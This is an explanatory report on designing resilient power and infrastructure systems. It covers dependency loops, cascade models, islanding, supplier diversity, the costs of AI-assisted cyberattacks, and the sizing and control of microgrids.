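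Suppose the town loses power at noon. At 8 p.m. the phones fail, so the crews trying to restart the grid can no longer call each other. At midnight the taps run dry. After three days the hospital's generator runs out of diesel, and the depot can't resupply it because it has no power to pump fuel and no phones to take orders.

Power and phones each need the other to restart, which does no harm while the phone batteries last. The Portuguese grid fully recovered at 00:22 the next day and the Spanish grid at 4:00, according to Power Peak Digest, so phones with eight hours of battery would have failed before either country had fully recovered its power.

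Planners can find such loops by drawing an arrow from each service to everything it needs to restart. If the arrows lead from a service back to itself, no restart order will work unless something outside the loop supplies a missing item. In the town, a radio network with its own generator would break the loop between power and phones. A hand pump at the fuel depot would break another loop, in which the depot needs power and the power station needs fuel.

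The item that breaks the loop has to work when needed. Black start means restarting a power system without electricity from outside, and by 15:30 Spain had eight separate areas running this way. Some of the first attempts failed, and heise's *Blackout on the Iberian Peninsula* notes that units meant to be capable of a black start sometimes failed to do so. Digital Substation calls for mandatory tests every three years and after significant changes to voltage control or protection systems.

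A map of the grid alone may not show the most important dependencies. For Amsterdam, Frankfurt and Paris, *SPARC* simulated removing substations in order of betweenness, which measures how many of the shortest routes across the grid pass through each one. Internet facilities lost power no faster than when substations failed at random, because the substations that many facilities shared did not rank high. Tracing supplies back from the critical loads is therefore a better approach. It can reveal, for example, that a hospital and its emergency phone exchange depend on the same substation even though they have different suppliers.

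### Models of how failures spread

Motter and Lai (2002), in *Cascade-based attacks on complex networks*, applied the logic of the three-line example to whole networks. In their model, one unit of flow travels between every pair of nodes by the shortest path. A node's load L is the number of paths that pass through it, and its capacity is

C = (1 + α)L

where α is the spare margin. Limits of 85 MW and 100 MW in the earlier example correspond to margins of 0.42 and 0.67. Motter and Lai remove one node, recalculate the paths, remove every node that is now overloaded, and repeat until the failures stop. They measure the damage by the share of nodes left in the largest connected group.

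The result depended on how evenly the network spread its load. In a network of about 5,000 nodes where a few hubs had many links, removing the most heavily loaded node cut off more than 60% of the others when each node could carry 20% more than its normal load. In a network where every node had three links, removing one caused no cascade, even when each could carry only 5% more than normal. The western United States power grid behaved more like the network with hubs. Removing one heavily loaded node left less than half of the grid connected, even when every node could carry twice its normal load. Random failures caused no large cascade in the grid.

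This supports spreading load over many similar units, particularly against an attacker who can choose the target. But the measure of damage counts every small fragment as lost, even an island that can supply itself from its own generator, so the model leaves out the main benefit of islanding. *Network Overload due to Massive Attacks* (2018) found that the small groups left at the end of such a cascade are not overloaded, although they add nothing to transport across the whole network.

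In *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks*, Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues (2009) modeled services that depend on each other. They paired each node in one network, such as a power station, with a randomly chosen node in another, such as a communications computer. If either fails, so does its partner. A node also fails if it loses its connection to the main body of its own network. One failure can therefore pass back and forth between the networks many times.

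For two paired, randomly wired networks to hold together, the average number of links per node has to stay above about 2.45, compared with 1 for a single network. If nodes have four links on average, a single network does not fall apart completely until about 75% of its nodes have failed at random, while the paired networks collapse after losing about 39%. The collapse is also sudden, with about 31% of the nodes still working just before that point and almost none just after it.

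These figures rest on the harsh assumption that every node depends completely on one partner and fails as soon as the partner does. Real phone masts have batteries, and a power station can often run for a while without its data link. Each battery, manual control or local generator removes one of the dependencies that spread the failure in the model, or delays its effect. The practical lesson from Buldyrev and colleagues is to reduce the number of such dependencies, which may protect a service better than adding links within one network.

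Brummitt and colleagues asked how many links two neighboring grids should have. They used a sandpile model, in which grains of load fall on random nodes. When a node reaches its capacity, it topples and passes one grain to each neighbor, and the neighbors may topple in turn. Each network had 2,000 nodes, and each node had a probability p of being linked to the other network.

As p rose from near zero to about 0.075, the chance that a cascade would topple more than half of a given network fell by about 70%, because the neighboring network absorbed excess load. Above 0.075, the chance rose again, because cascades crossed between the networks more easily and the extra links added load to the system. At a p of about 0.075, the two networks had about 150 links between them.

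The best number of links between the two networks depended on which cascades the designer wanted to avoid. Complete isolation produced the fewest small cascades. Adding links always made the largest cascades across both networks bigger, though mainly because each link also added capacity and load. When the networks were unequal, the best number of links was lower for the one with less capacity. A utility that chooses the best number of links for its own customers may therefore increase the risk of a region-wide blackout.

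Applying the value of 0.075 to a real grid would be a mistake. Brummitt and colleagues acknowledge that the sandpile does not follow the laws that govern electric current, and that its load does not flow from generators to customers. They also tested two real grids in the southeastern United States, with 439 and 504 nodes and only eight links between them. At that level of connection, adding links still reduced large cascades in each grid.

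### Why network maps can mislead

In *Do topological models provide good information about electricity infrastructure vulnerability?*, Hines, Cotilla-Sanchez and Blumsack (2010) tested whether a map of nodes and links is enough to assess a grid's vulnerability. They removed up to ten nodes from each of 40 areas of the eastern US grid, choosing the nodes at random or by one of four rankings. For each attack, they calculated two measures from the map alone and the size of the blackout from a simulation of power flow.

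The simulation used an approximation in which the power between two nodes depends on the difference between their voltage angles, θ, and on the reactance X of the line that joins them:

Power from node i to node j = (θᵢ − θⱼ) / Xᵢⱼ

After each failure, the program recalculated every flow, tripped lines that stayed badly overloaded, and moved on to the next failure. If the grid broke apart, generators in each piece could adjust their output by up to 10%. If that was not enough, the program shut down generators or cut off customers until supply matched demand. Power in this simulation could move to distant lines, while many map-based models pass it to the nearest neighbors.

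The two methods showed the same broad trends, including that deliberate attacks do more harm than random failures, but their results matched poorly in individual cases. The correlation between blackout size and connectivity loss, the share of generators that nodes can no longer reach, was only 0.48, where 1 would be a perfect match. Many attacks that left over 90% of those connections intact still caused very large blackouts. The methods also gave different results for which attack was worst. In the power-flow simulation, the worst attack removed the ten nodes that carried the most power and blacked out 72% of demand on average, compared with 20% for ten random failures.

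This weakens any argument for decentralization that relies only on a network map. Hines and colleagues concluded that defending the busiest and best-connected substations is probably a cost-effective way to reduce risk, which supports protecting the central system. However, the approximation in their simulation does not calculate voltage levels, so it could not have reproduced the overvoltage in Spain.

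### Splitting a grid on purpose

Large grids seem to be more prone to large cascades. *Islanding the power grid on the transmission level* (Mureddu, Caldarelli and colleagues, 2016) cites simulations by Pahwa and colleagues in which larger grids were less resilient. It also cites proposals for an optimal grid size that balances reliability against profit. In simple sandpile models, the chance of a cascade larger than s falls roughly as 1/√s, so a cascade 100 times as large is only a tenth as likely. Splitting a grid into islands limits the loss, because a cascade of overloads cannot spread beyond the island where it starts.

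Mureddu and colleagues tested whether pieces of the German and Italian transmission grids could supply themselves. They removed lines either at random or, to imitate an intelligent attack, in order of betweenness, a measure of how many of the grid's shortest paths run through a line. They then checked whether the conventional generators in each fragment could meet its demand without overloading the remaining lines. Fragments were more likely to pass when lines were removed by betweenness, so a targeted attack may leave more workable islands than scattered failures do.

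The test covered only the steady state after separation, so a fragment could pass and still lose power in the first few seconds, as Iberia did. The test also used the same kind of approximation as Hines and colleagues and ignored minute-to-minute changes in wind and sunshine.

Other studies show that splitting a grid can have drawbacks. According to *Long-range Response in AC Electricity Grids* (2015), changes in power flow cannot spread between two regions that have only one connection, but each region must be able to run alone if that connection fails. *A State-Level Assessment of Space Weather Impact on the Virginia Power Grid* (2026) simulated the currents that solar storms drive through power lines. In some scenarios, isolating one to three substations increased the estimated losses, apparently because the currents moved to other parts of the grid.

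It may be possible to stop overloads from spreading without disconnecting parts of a grid. *Network isolators inhibit failure spreading in complex networks* describes a simulation of the Scandinavian grid with two Norwegian substations rebuilt and a line added. With the right electrical properties, the resulting links kept a line failure on one side from changing the flows on the other, while allowing more connection than before. Both sides would still share one frequency, so a large loss of generation would affect both.

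The number of islands to plan for depends on the attack. *Proactive Islanding of the Power Grid to Mitigate High-Impact Low-Frequency Events* (2019) suggests a few islands when damage is likely to be local and more for a coordinated attack at many points. It also favors boundaries that keep supply and demand nearly balanced within each island and require switching few lines. *Spectral matrix methods for partitioning power grids* (2010) recommends closely monitoring the lines on such a boundary, because a saboteur who cuts them can create an island when nobody has prepared for one.

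*Planning-Stage Assessment of Battery-Supported Regional Islanding* (2026), a study of South Australia, provides a method for a first check. The designer models the region with every line that crosses the proposed boundary removed, keeps the generators, batteries and demand inside, and checks whether the remaining lines can carry the flows. A design that passes then needs a second simulation that covers voltage, frequency and protection settings during the seconds of separation. For a cyberattack, the designer should run this second simulation twice, once with automatic load shedding working and once with it disabled.

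## Choosing how many independent units to build

A failure can't cascade between units that aren't linked, but an attack that works on all of them can still cause a common-cause failure. This can limit the benefit of splitting up a service, no matter how many units the designer adds.

### One large plant or a hundred small ones

In a simplified example, a city can get its power from one 100-megawatt (MW) plant or from 100 plants of 1 MW each. Attackers have a 5% chance of shutting down any given plant in a year. There are no overload cascades, so each failure removes only that plant's output. The average loss is then 5 MW in both designs.

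The chance of a large loss is very different. The single plant loses either nothing or all 100 MW, so the chance of losing at least 20 MW is 5%. For the small plants to lose that much, at least 20 of them have to fail. If each one fails independently of the others, the chance is

P = Σ C(100, k) × 0.05^k × 0.95^(100 − k), for k from 20 to 100

where C(100, k) is the number of ways to pick k plants out of 100. The answer is about one in ten million.

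In exchange, the city has to put up with frequent small losses, since the chance that at least one small plant fails is 99.4%. These losses hardly matter if the grid can make up a few missing megawatts, but they matter more if a break-in at even the smallest site could hurt someone. Splitting also does no good if the service needs every unit, because it only gives attackers more targets. If water has to pass through ten pumping stations in a row, each with a 5% chance of failing, the chance that the flow stops is 40%.

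Small sites may also be easier to breach than large ones. The table shows what happens to the 100 small plants as their defenses get worse.

| Chance of losing each small plant | Average loss | Chance of losing at least 20 MW |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5 MW | 1 in 10 million |
| 10% | 10 MW | 0.2% |
| 14% | 14 MW | 6% |
| 15% | 15 MW | 11% |

The small plants have a higher average loss than the large one if each is even slightly easier to breach. But a large loss remains less likely with the small plants until each has nearly a 14% chance of failing, almost three times that of the large plant. So a city with plenty of reserve power can accept somewhat weaker defenses at each site, while a city with none probably can't.

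### Units that share a flaw

Now suppose 60 of the small plants use the same controller, and attackers have a 2% chance of finding a flaw in it and using it against all 60. Each plant's total chance of failing is still 5%, so the average loss is still 5 MW. But the chance of losing at least 20 MW rises from one in ten million to about 2%, almost entirely because of the shared flaw.

Adding more plants of the same kind would not help. A standard formula gives the effective number of independent units, meaning the number whose combined output would vary as much as that of the real fleet:

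Effective number = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

Here N is the actual number of units and ρ is the average correlation between the failures of any two units. ρ is 0 if units fail independently and 1 if they always fail together. In this example ρ is about 0.14, so the 100 plants are equivalent to about seven independent ones. A thousand 0.1 MW plants, 60% of which use the same controller, would still be equivalent to about seven.

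Buying from more suppliers lowers the correlation, but it can make things worse at first. Suppose each supplier provides an equal share of the plants, each has its own 2% chance of a flaw that stops all its equipment, and there are no other break-ins.

| Suppliers | Share of each | Chance of losing at least 20 MW | Chance of losing at least 50 MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 MW | 2% | 2% |
| 2 | 50 MW | 4% | 4% |
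| 5 | 20 MW | 9.6% | 1 in 13,000 |
| 10 | 10 MW | 1.6% | under 1 in a million |
| 20 | 5 MW | 0.06% | practically zero |

With five suppliers there are five possible flaws, any one of which is enough to deprive the city of 20 MW. The risk of that loss falls only when no supplier provides 20 MW. A designer should therefore first decide how much capacity the service can tolerate losing, then keep every supplier's share well below that amount to leave a margin for separate break-ins. With six suppliers of about 17 MW each, one shared flaw and three separate break-ins would be enough to cause a 20 MW loss.

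Counting brands can overstate how independent the units are, because different brands may contain the same software. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (Murphy and Stone, 2025) describes the 2014 Heartbleed flaw in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. Makers of industrial control systems and network equipment had built OpenSSL into their products, and their customers had to wait weeks for each maker to issue a fix. If the maker had gone out of business, no fix ever came. Owners can also introduce a shared weakness themselves, as happened with reused passwords at Polish wind and solar farms.

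### Software monoculture and the CrowdStrike outage

A large population of computers running the same software is called a monoculture, after fields planted with a single crop that one disease can wipe out. In *CyberInsecurity*, Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues (2003) applied the idea to Microsoft, whose near-monopoly on desktop computers they considered a security risk.

In 2006 Microsoft announced that Windows Vista would scramble its code to make worms and viruses less effective. Varying the code this way gives a single product some of the benefit of diversity without the cost of a second supplier. It doesn't protect against a stolen password or a bad update, which work however the code is arranged.

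The best-known recent common-cause failure began on July 19, 2024, when the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update file to its Falcon software, which monitors computers for attacks. Windows machines that loaded the file crashed and kept restarting. The file was available for only 78 minutes, according to Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update*. TechTarget's *CrowdStrike* reports major disruption at hospitals and airlines, and cites Microsoft's estimate that the file affected about 8.5 million devices. It took ten days to get about 99% of the Windows machines running Falcon back online, according to CrowdStrike's *Channel File 291 Incident Root Cause Analysis* (2024).

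This was an accident, but an attacker who took over a similar update system might reach just as many machines. The faulty software was a security product, so a utility that buys pumps from ten manufacturers but protects them all with one security product may have only one independent unit. The 8.5 million affected devices were under 1% of all Windows machines, so market share was also a poor guide to the damage. A designer should ask how much of the critical load depends on a product, even if the product is rare elsewhere.

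Diversity did protect some users. CrowdStrike's *Technical Details on Today's Outage* explains that Linux and macOS computers were unaffected because they did not use the faulty file. A cheaper precaution is to update a few sites first and wait before updating the rest. But waiting gives attackers time to turn a published fix into an attack on machines that don't have it yet, and Murphy and Stone expect AI to shorten the time they need. A delay of a few hours would have avoided CrowdStrike's faulty file, while a delay of several weeks would leave most sites open to a known flaw.

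### The price of diversity

Each additional supplier brings costs that don't depend on the number of sites. The operator has to stock another set of spare parts, test another set of updates and train staff on another system.

Training also affects how long an outage lasts. In the earlier example, ten crews needed ten days to clean 200 pumping stations. Suppose the utility splits the stations evenly between two products and trains five crews on each. A flaw in one product now stops only 100 stations, but only five crews can repair them, so the last station still returns after ten days. If the utility also pays to train all ten crews on both products, the last station returns after five days.

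AI may make software diversity cheaper by writing several versions of the same program. In *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement*, Almeida, Gashi and colleagues (2026) had 14 AI models write programs for three tasks, then paired the programs so that a pair failed only if both gave a wrong answer to the same input. Pairing improved reliability, but how much depended on the task, the programming language and the model settings.

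In a 1986 experiment by Knight and Leveson, programs that people had written separately tended to fail on the same inputs. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) reports that Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with 48 AI-written versions and also found many shared failures. These studies used small programs and counted ordinary errors, so they are only indirect evidence about security flaws in controllers. But they suggest that a manufacturer can't create independent products just by asking an AI model to write the code again. Even if it could, someone would have to test and maintain every version.

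### What an attack costs

The probabilities so far have treated attacks as if they were random, like equipment breakdowns. Attackers choose their targets, and what they choose depends partly on cost. A simple model has two parts:

Cost of attack = kF + nc

An attack costs kF + nc, where F is the fixed cost of finding a way into one product and building the tools, k is the number of different products attacked, n is the number of sites, and c is the cost of attacking each site. Supplier diversity raises kF, and dispersal raises nc.

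With invented figures of $100,000 for F and $2,000 for c, stopping 20 small plants costs the attacker $140,000 if they all use one product and $240,000 if they use two. If AI cuts both F and c to a tenth, the totals fall to $14,000 and $24,000. The second product still raises the attacker's cost by about 70%, but the increase is now $10,000 instead of $100,000. The defender's costs for spare parts and training may not have fallen.

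Attackers who want money also compare the cost with what they expect to gain. If each site brings in g on average, attacking one product is profitable once the number of sites exceeds F / (g − c). With g at $3,000, attackers need more than 100 sites to make a profit at the old costs, but only four at the new ones. With g at $1,500, no number of sites was profitable at the old costs, because each one cost more to attack than it brought in, but eight are enough at the new costs. Some small operators have been safe only because robbing them was unprofitable, and AI can make it profitable.

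Carlini, Nasr and colleagues make this argument about software in general in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (2025). Attackers have concentrated on products with millions of users because finding a flaw costs about the same however many users a program has. To see whether AI changes this, they had a model examine 200 browser extensions with fewer than 1,000 users each. It found 54 possible flaws, of which 19 were real and three were serious. The search cost $270, or $90 per serious flaw. Carlini and colleagues thought this was still too expensive to be profitable but expected prices to fall.

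They also tested whether a model could adapt an attack to each victim, which would lower c. Given one set of instructions, the model altered the login systems of five kinds of web server, though it failed to restart one server. This weakens the case for diversity, which assumes that attackers must redo much of their work for each new system.

Later studies give costs for other steps. *Taint-Style Vulnerability Detection and Confirmation for Node.js Packages Using LLM Agent Reasoning* (2026) puts the average cost of checking a software package for certain kinds of flaw at about nine cents. In *Patch-to-PoC* (2026), reproducing a known flaw in the Linux operating system cost $4 to $5 per attempt. In *Aftershock* (2026), adapting known Linux flaws to different versions of Android worked in 17 of 38 attempts and cost $1,692 per success. The higher figure suggests that variety still adds to attackers'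 costs, although these two studies measured different tasks. None of the studies involved industrial controllers, which attackers may have to buy and test. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) warns against assuming that a finished attack will cost no more than the AI computing behind it.

A real campaign shows how little effort an attacker may need for each site. Between January 11 and February 18, 2026, someone with limited skills used commercial AI services to break into more than 600 FortiGate firewalls in over 55 countries. AWS's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026) found no sign that the attacker had exploited a software flaw. The attacker got in through management pages that were open to the internet and protected by weak passwords, and moved on to easier targets when defenses were better.

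That behavior fits the mathematical model in *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022), in which attackers give up once the defender spends more than a certain "price of deterrence". A state trying to black out a city is harder to deter because it doesn't need to make a profit. Raising its costs helps mainly by limiting how many sites it can reach with a given budget and staff.

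### When both sides spend more

AI makes it cheaper to find flaws for defenders too. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, asked who gains when both sides do more searching. In their model a system has N flaws. The attacker finds A of them at random and the defender finds and fixes D. As long as neither side has found them all, the expected number that only the attacker knows is

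A × (1 − D/N)

With ten flaws, if each side finds two, the attacker has 1.6 usable ones on average. That average rises to 2.5 if each side finds five, then falls to 1.6 if each finds eight and to zero if both find all ten. More effort on both sides therefore helps the attacker at first, because each side tends to find flaws the other has missed, but it later helps the defender, who has few flaws left to fix.

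Using more suppliers can push a defender back toward the stage that favors attackers. Suppose a second product adds ten more flaws, and each side still finds eight in total. The attacker now has 8 × (1 − 8/20) = 4.8 usable flaws. Even if each one opens only half as many sites as before, together they are equivalent to 2.4 of the original flaws, up from 1.6. The operator is less likely to lose everything at once, but partial losses become more frequent.

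In the model, a flaw is closed as soon as the defender finds it. In practice it stays open until someone installs the fix, which may take months at a small waterworks with no technical staff. Garfinkel and Dafoe also assume that no new flaws appear during the contest. They think defense would clearly win in the long run only if defenders could find most flaws faster than new software introduced them.

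Layers of defense offer another way to keep up. Lohn (2026), in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, gives the chance that at least one of N independent attacks gets through n layers, each of which fails with probability p:

L = 1 − (1 − pⁿ)^N

If each layer of defense fails 10% of the time, there is a 63% chance that at least one of 1,000 attacks gets through three layers, but only a 0.1% chance that one gets through six. Lohn concludes that a few extra layers can offset an enormous increase in attacks. This holds only if the layers fail independently, so two layers that accept the same administrator's password may count as one.

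The result somewhat favors large sites. Adding three layers of protection to one central plant means buying and maintaining three layers, while 100 small plants would need 300 for the same protection. Cloud Security Alliance's *Core Collapse* (2026) is less optimistic than Lohn because attackers need only one path to succeed, while defenders have to account for every path. A large plant also has many paths, but one team can watch them.

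### The weakest link among small operators

If many organizations run the units, the safety of each may depend on how much the others spend on protection. The economist Jack Hirshleifer described this problem in 1983 with an island protected by dikes. Each landowner builds one stretch, and the sea comes in over the lowest. Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* applies the idea to computer systems and compares it with a "total effort" case, in which reliability depends on everyone's combined work, and a "best shot" case, in which it depends only on whoever does the most.

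In Varian's weakest-link model, two operators choose efforts x₁ and x₂. The first one's payoff is

P(min(x₁, x₂)) × v − c × x₁

where P is the chance that the system works, v is what that is worth to the operator and c is the cost of each unit of effort. Effort beyond the other operator's level adds cost but no safety, so nobody has a reason to exceed it. The operator with the least to gain for each dollar spent sets the level for everyone.

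Adding operators makes such a system less reliable if their costs differ, since each newcomer may be the weakest. If all the operators are identical, their number makes no difference. But real organizations are very unequal. Murphy and Stone cite a British government survey in which only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, and only 40% had adopted two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password.

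Varian's results also bear on Vitalik Buterin's proposal to make owners liable when an AI takes over their equipment. In the weakest-link case, making operators pay for any damage does not generally produce the right level of effort. A negligence rule works better. Under this rule, a court or regulator sets a standard of care, and only operators who fall below it have to pay. For a small waterworks, the standard might include removing controllers from the internet and changing default passwords.

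A designer can also avoid creating a weakest link. When the 100 plants are independent, a badly defended plant loses only its own megawatt. They come to resemble Hirshleifer's island if a break-in at one plant gives access to the rest, through a common network or a shared contractor of the kind many US water utilities use. Blocking logins between sites confines most of the harm from poor security to the owner responsible for it, which gives that owner a better reason to fix it.

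### Sharing the cost of defense

Small operators can share their defenses. A hundred sites that share a $1 million security center pay $10,000 each, and AI could reduce that further. Murphy and Stone expect AI to help defenders keep track of their equipment, check new code and spot suspicious traffic. They think defenders will eventually gain a decisive advantage in detecting intruders, but they expect poorly defended organizations to benefit late because each has its own mix of old systems to connect. A shared provider could do much of the work of connecting those systems.

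The provider then becomes a new common point of failure, because it usually has access to every site it protects. AWS found clusters of hacked firewalls that suggested service providers or large organizations were managing many devices. Using the same AI model everywhere could have a similar effect. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* argues that if one model writes, defends and tests the software, all three stages can miss the same flaws.

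To weigh the two effects in the plant example, suppose each small plant has a 14% chance of failing when it defends itself. A shared provider cuts this to 3%, but attackers have a 2% chance of taking over the provider and stopping all 100 plants.

| Design | Average loss | Chance of losing at least 20 MW | Chance of losing all 100 MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| One large plant | 5 MW | 5% | 5% |
| 100 plants defending themselves | 14 MW | 6% | practically zero |
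| 100 plants with a shared provider | 4.9 MW | 2% | 2% |

With these numbers, the provider is worth having unless the city's main concern is losing everything at once. But if attackers could breach the provider as easily as the large plant, the chance of losing all 100 MW would be 5% again, so the city would be no better protected against a total blackout after paying for 100 small plants. The average loss would also be higher than the large plant's.

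The harm attackers could do by taking over the provider depends heavily on what it can do at each site. If it can only receive data, they could leak information but could not use it to stop the plants. If it also has to install updates, it can do so at a few sites at a time, with staff at each site able to refuse or reverse the change. These limits slow the provider's response to a real attack, so each site needs someone who can act on a warning at any hour. For the smallest operators, that person may cost more than the monitoring.

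## Designing a power supply that can run as an island

Once a utility has decided how many independent units it wants, it has to design each one to work without the main grid. Designers usually start by listing the critical loads and drawing a boundary around them. They then choose sources and storage, add a switch that disconnects the site from the grid, and pick a control scheme. They deal with black start, reconnection and protection against short circuits last, though these often force changes to the earlier choices.

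The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) publishes most of the relevant standards and is revising several of them. The table draws on a status list by IEEE (2026), IEEE's *Project Authorization Requests (PARs)* (2026), and *IEEE 2030.7-Rev Update* (2026), an advisory from NRECA, the association of US rural electric cooperatives.

| Design step | IEEE document | Status in 2026 |
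|---|---|---|
| Planning, loads and boundary | 2030.9-2019 and the older guide to islands, 1547.4-2011 | 1547.4 under revision |
| Connecting, disconnecting and reconnecting sources | 1547-2018 | Expires in 2028, under revision |
| Connecting batteries | 1547.9-2022 | Current until 2032 |
| Microgrid controller | 2030.7-2017 | Becomes inactive in December 2027, under revision |
| Testing the controller | 2030.8-2018 | Under revision |
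| Short-circuit protection | 2030.12-2025 | Current |

### Critical loads and the boundary

An imaginary town wants to keep four services running.

| Critical load | Average demand | How long it can wait for power |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital | 600 kW | Seconds for operating rooms, minutes for most wards |
| Water pumps | 250 kW | 12 hours, until the tanks run dry |
| Food cold store | 100 kW | Several hours |
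| Phone exchange and emergency dispatch | 50 kW | 8 hours on batteries |

The town needs enough fuel to meet its average demand of 1 megawatt (MW) and generators large enough to meet its peak. If demand can reach 1.5 MW, three 750-kilowatt generators would cover it even with one broken down. A large pump motor can draw about six times its normal current for a few seconds when it starts, which could overload the island. Starting the pumps one at a time, or through equipment that brings them up to speed gradually, prevents this.

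Who has to cooperate depends on where the island's boundary lies. In *Overview of Functional Technical Requirements for Intentional Islands*, Narang, Gonzalez and colleagues (2022) distinguish islands that contain only a customer's own equipment, such as one on a hospital campus, from islands that include part of the utility's network. The second kind may cover a section of a feeder (a line that carries power from a substation to customers), a whole feeder or everything the substation supplies.

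If a town's pumps are two kilometers from its hospital, the town could build one island that connects them through the utility's feeder, or a separate island at each site. A single island can share generators, but it depends on the feeder and the utility's switches. It also includes every house and shop along the line, so the designer needs a way to disconnect them, or they will use up the power meant for the hospital. Two islands are more independent, but each needs its own spare generator.

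Some systems called microgrids can't do this job. A virtual power plant is a group of scattered batteries, generators and flexible loads that an operator controls together over a network. Narang and colleagues point out that the group as a whole cannot run as an island. An ordinary emergency generator can supply alarms, exit lighting and other safety equipment, but designers typically plan for it to run for hours, not weeks.

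### Sizing the fuel, panels and battery

An average load of 1 MW uses 24 megawatt-hours (MWh) a day. The town installs solar panels rated at 3 MW, with a capacity factor of 15%, which means that over time they produce 15% of what they would at full output around the clock:

3 MW × 24 hours × 0.15 = 10.8 MWh a day

Diesel generators have to supply the other 13.2 MWh a day, or about 185 MWh over 14 days. If the generators burn 0.27 liters per kilowatt-hour, the town needs roughly 50,000 liters of diesel.

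The 15% is an average, and an attacker may strike in bad weather. In this table the cloudy period has a capacity factor of 5%.

| Weather | Solar per day | Generators per day | Diesel for 14 days | Diesel for 21 days | How long 50,000 liters lasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 10.8 MWh | 13.2 MWh | 50,000 liters | 75,000 liters | 14 days |
| Cloudy | 3.6 MWh | 20.4 MWh | 77,000 liters | 116,000 liters | 9 days |
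| No solar output | 0 | 24 MWh | 91,000 liters | 136,000 liters | 8 days |

A tank sized for an average fortnight therefore runs out a day before the end of a cloudy ten-day outage, the length assumed earlier for an attack on many similar sites. It falls far short of the three-week regional outage. Using less power is one way to make the tank last longer. If the town can cut its critical load from 1 MW to 0.7 MW, for instance by pumping less water, 50,000 liters lasts the whole cloudy fortnight.

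A battery can't make up the difference. One that stores 4 MWh could carry the full critical load for four hours, but it holds only as much usable energy as about 1,100 liters of diesel. Replacing all the diesel for an average fortnight would take 46 such batteries, fully charged at the start. Adding enough panels would be expensive too. With enough storage to get through the nights, 6.7 MW of panels would cover the load in average weather, but the cloudy fortnight would need 20 MW.

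The battery can move solar energy from noon to evening, which the 50,000-liter figure assumes. If the panels' 10.8 MWh arrives in a smooth curve over ten hours of daylight, output exceeds the 1 MW load for about six hours, leaving a surplus of 2.7 MWh. Without a battery, the town would waste that energy and burn an extra 10,000 liters over the fortnight. The battery also responds almost instantly, so it can keep the island powered while the generators start.

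For a two-week outage, a larger fuel tank can replace the panels and doesn't depend on the weather. The panels become more valuable as the outage gets longer, because they keep producing power after the fuel is gone.

### Why most solar inverters stop when the grid fails

An island can have enough energy and still fail to run, because most solar inverters are grid-following. They measure the grid's voltage wave and feed in current in step with it, as T&D World's *Why the Future of Renewable Integration Depends on Choosing the Right Technology* explains. Without that wave, they shut down.

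When a line loses its connection to the grid but local sources keep it live, it becomes an unintentional island. IEEE 1547-2018 also requires those sources to detect the island and stop energizing the line within two seconds. *A Primer on the Unintentional Islanding Protection Requirement in IEEE Std 1547-2018* (Narang, Gonzalez and Ingram, 2022) gives two main reasons. Utility workers may touch a line they believe is dead, and sources that were not built to control voltage and frequency can damage equipment.

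An unintentional island can last only if local output almost exactly matches local demand at the moment of separation. Otherwise voltage or frequency moves out of range, and the inverters trip. To detect the rare islands where output and demand do match closely, many inverters continually nudge the frequency or voltage. This has almost no effect on a large grid, so if the frequency or voltage shifts in response, the inverter is probably in an island, and it shuts down.

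In a regional blackout, the 100,000 solar roofs described earlier would normally produce nothing, even at noon and even if no attacker had tampered with them. Solar panels can supply a house during a blackout only if the system can disconnect from the grid and form its own voltage.

The standard allows a source to form an intentional island instead of shutting down, provided the island is disconnected from the utility's network. Ordinary inverters inside the boundary can join if the island's operator permits it. They may keep running their detection tests, though, so the equipment that sets the island's frequency has to be strong enough to hold it steady when those tests try to shift it.

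### Grid-forming sources and the droop rule

Every island needs at least one source that sets the voltage and frequency for the others. A diesel generator does this with a spinning machine, while a grid-forming inverter, usually fed by a battery, produces its own voltage wave electronically. An island with only one such source loses power if that source fails, so two are safer. Pairing a battery inverter with a generator also avoids relying on two units with the same software.

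When several sources form the grid together, they need a way to divide the load. The usual method, called droop, makes each source lower its frequency slightly as its output rises:

f = f₀ − m(P − P₀)

Here f is the frequency, P is the source's output, f₀ is the frequency when the output equals the set value P₀, and m is the slope, in hertz (Hz) per kilowatt. In this example f₀ is 60 Hz for both sources.

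| | Generator | Battery inverter |
|---|---|---|
| Rating | 1,000 kW | 500 kW |
| P₀ | 400 kW | 200 kW |
| m | 0.001 Hz per kW | 0.002 Hz per kW |
| Output when the load is 600 kW | 400 kW | 200 kW |
| Output when the load is 900 kW | 600 kW | 300 kW |

When the load rises by 300 kW, the generator supplies 200 kW of the increase and the battery supplies 100 kW, without any messages between them. Both then run at 59.8 Hz (60 − 0.001 × 200 = 60 − 0.002 × 100 = 59.8). If the battery briefly supplied more than its share, its frequency would drop below the generator's and its voltage wave would fall behind. That would shift load back to the generator until the two frequencies matched again.

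The island can run at 59.8 Hz for some time before a controller returns it to 60 Hz by raising each P₀ to the new output. Droop also handles a surplus. When the panels produce too much and the battery is nearly full, the battery inverter can raise the frequency, and suitably programmed solar inverters reduce their output in response.

In hardware tests by NREL, a US energy laboratory, some grid-forming inverters had a different voltage slope from the one the testers had set. Inverters use this slope to share reactive power, through a droop rule similar to the one for frequency. Badly matched settings can make sources work against each other until voltage and frequency oscillate. Simulation can reveal this problem before construction, but Jhala and colleagues note that for larger networks, a few seconds of microgrid behavior may take several hours to compute.

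Grid-forming inverters don't yet have a finished international standard. *UNIFI Specifications for Grid-Forming Inverter-Based Resources* (2026), by the UNIFI Consortium, a US research group, sets requirements meant to let different makers' inverters work together. The IEC, the international electrical standards body, is writing a joint standard with IEEE. In *Grid Forming Converter Standard Development*, Baitch (2026) estimated in July that the working draft was 60% complete and expected it to be finished by the end of the year, with wider review to follow. Until the standard is finished, a town that wants inverters from two makers should write the required behavior into both contracts and test the units together.

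### Disconnecting and shedding load

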